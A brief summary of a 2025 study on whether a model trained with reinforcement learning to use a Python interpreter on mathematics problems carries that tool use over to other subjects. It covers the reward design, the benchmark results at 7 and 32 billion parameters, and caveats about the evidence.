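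Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, tested whether tool use learned on mathematics transfers to other subjects. Their method, TGRL (later renamed RITE), trains a model to use a Python interpreter, with only mathematics problems as training data. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A format reward between −1 and 1 depends on whether the tool calls have valid syntax, and no model judges the code.

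On three general benchmarks, the trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2%. An untrained model of the same size scored 44.7% without the interpreter and 38.7% with it, so the interpreter lowered the score until the model learned to use it. At 32 billion parameters, the trained model scored 62.0%, compared with 57.9% for ReTool with both its stages. At least one of these benchmarks includes mathematics questions alongside physics, biology and philosophy, so they aren't wholly unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues found the same trends in accuracy, number of turns and response length in the other subjects as in mathematics. They take this as evidence that the model learned patterns of tool use that don't depend on the subject. Each program has to work only once, on a question the model can see, so the reward doesn't measure whether the code would work on another question.
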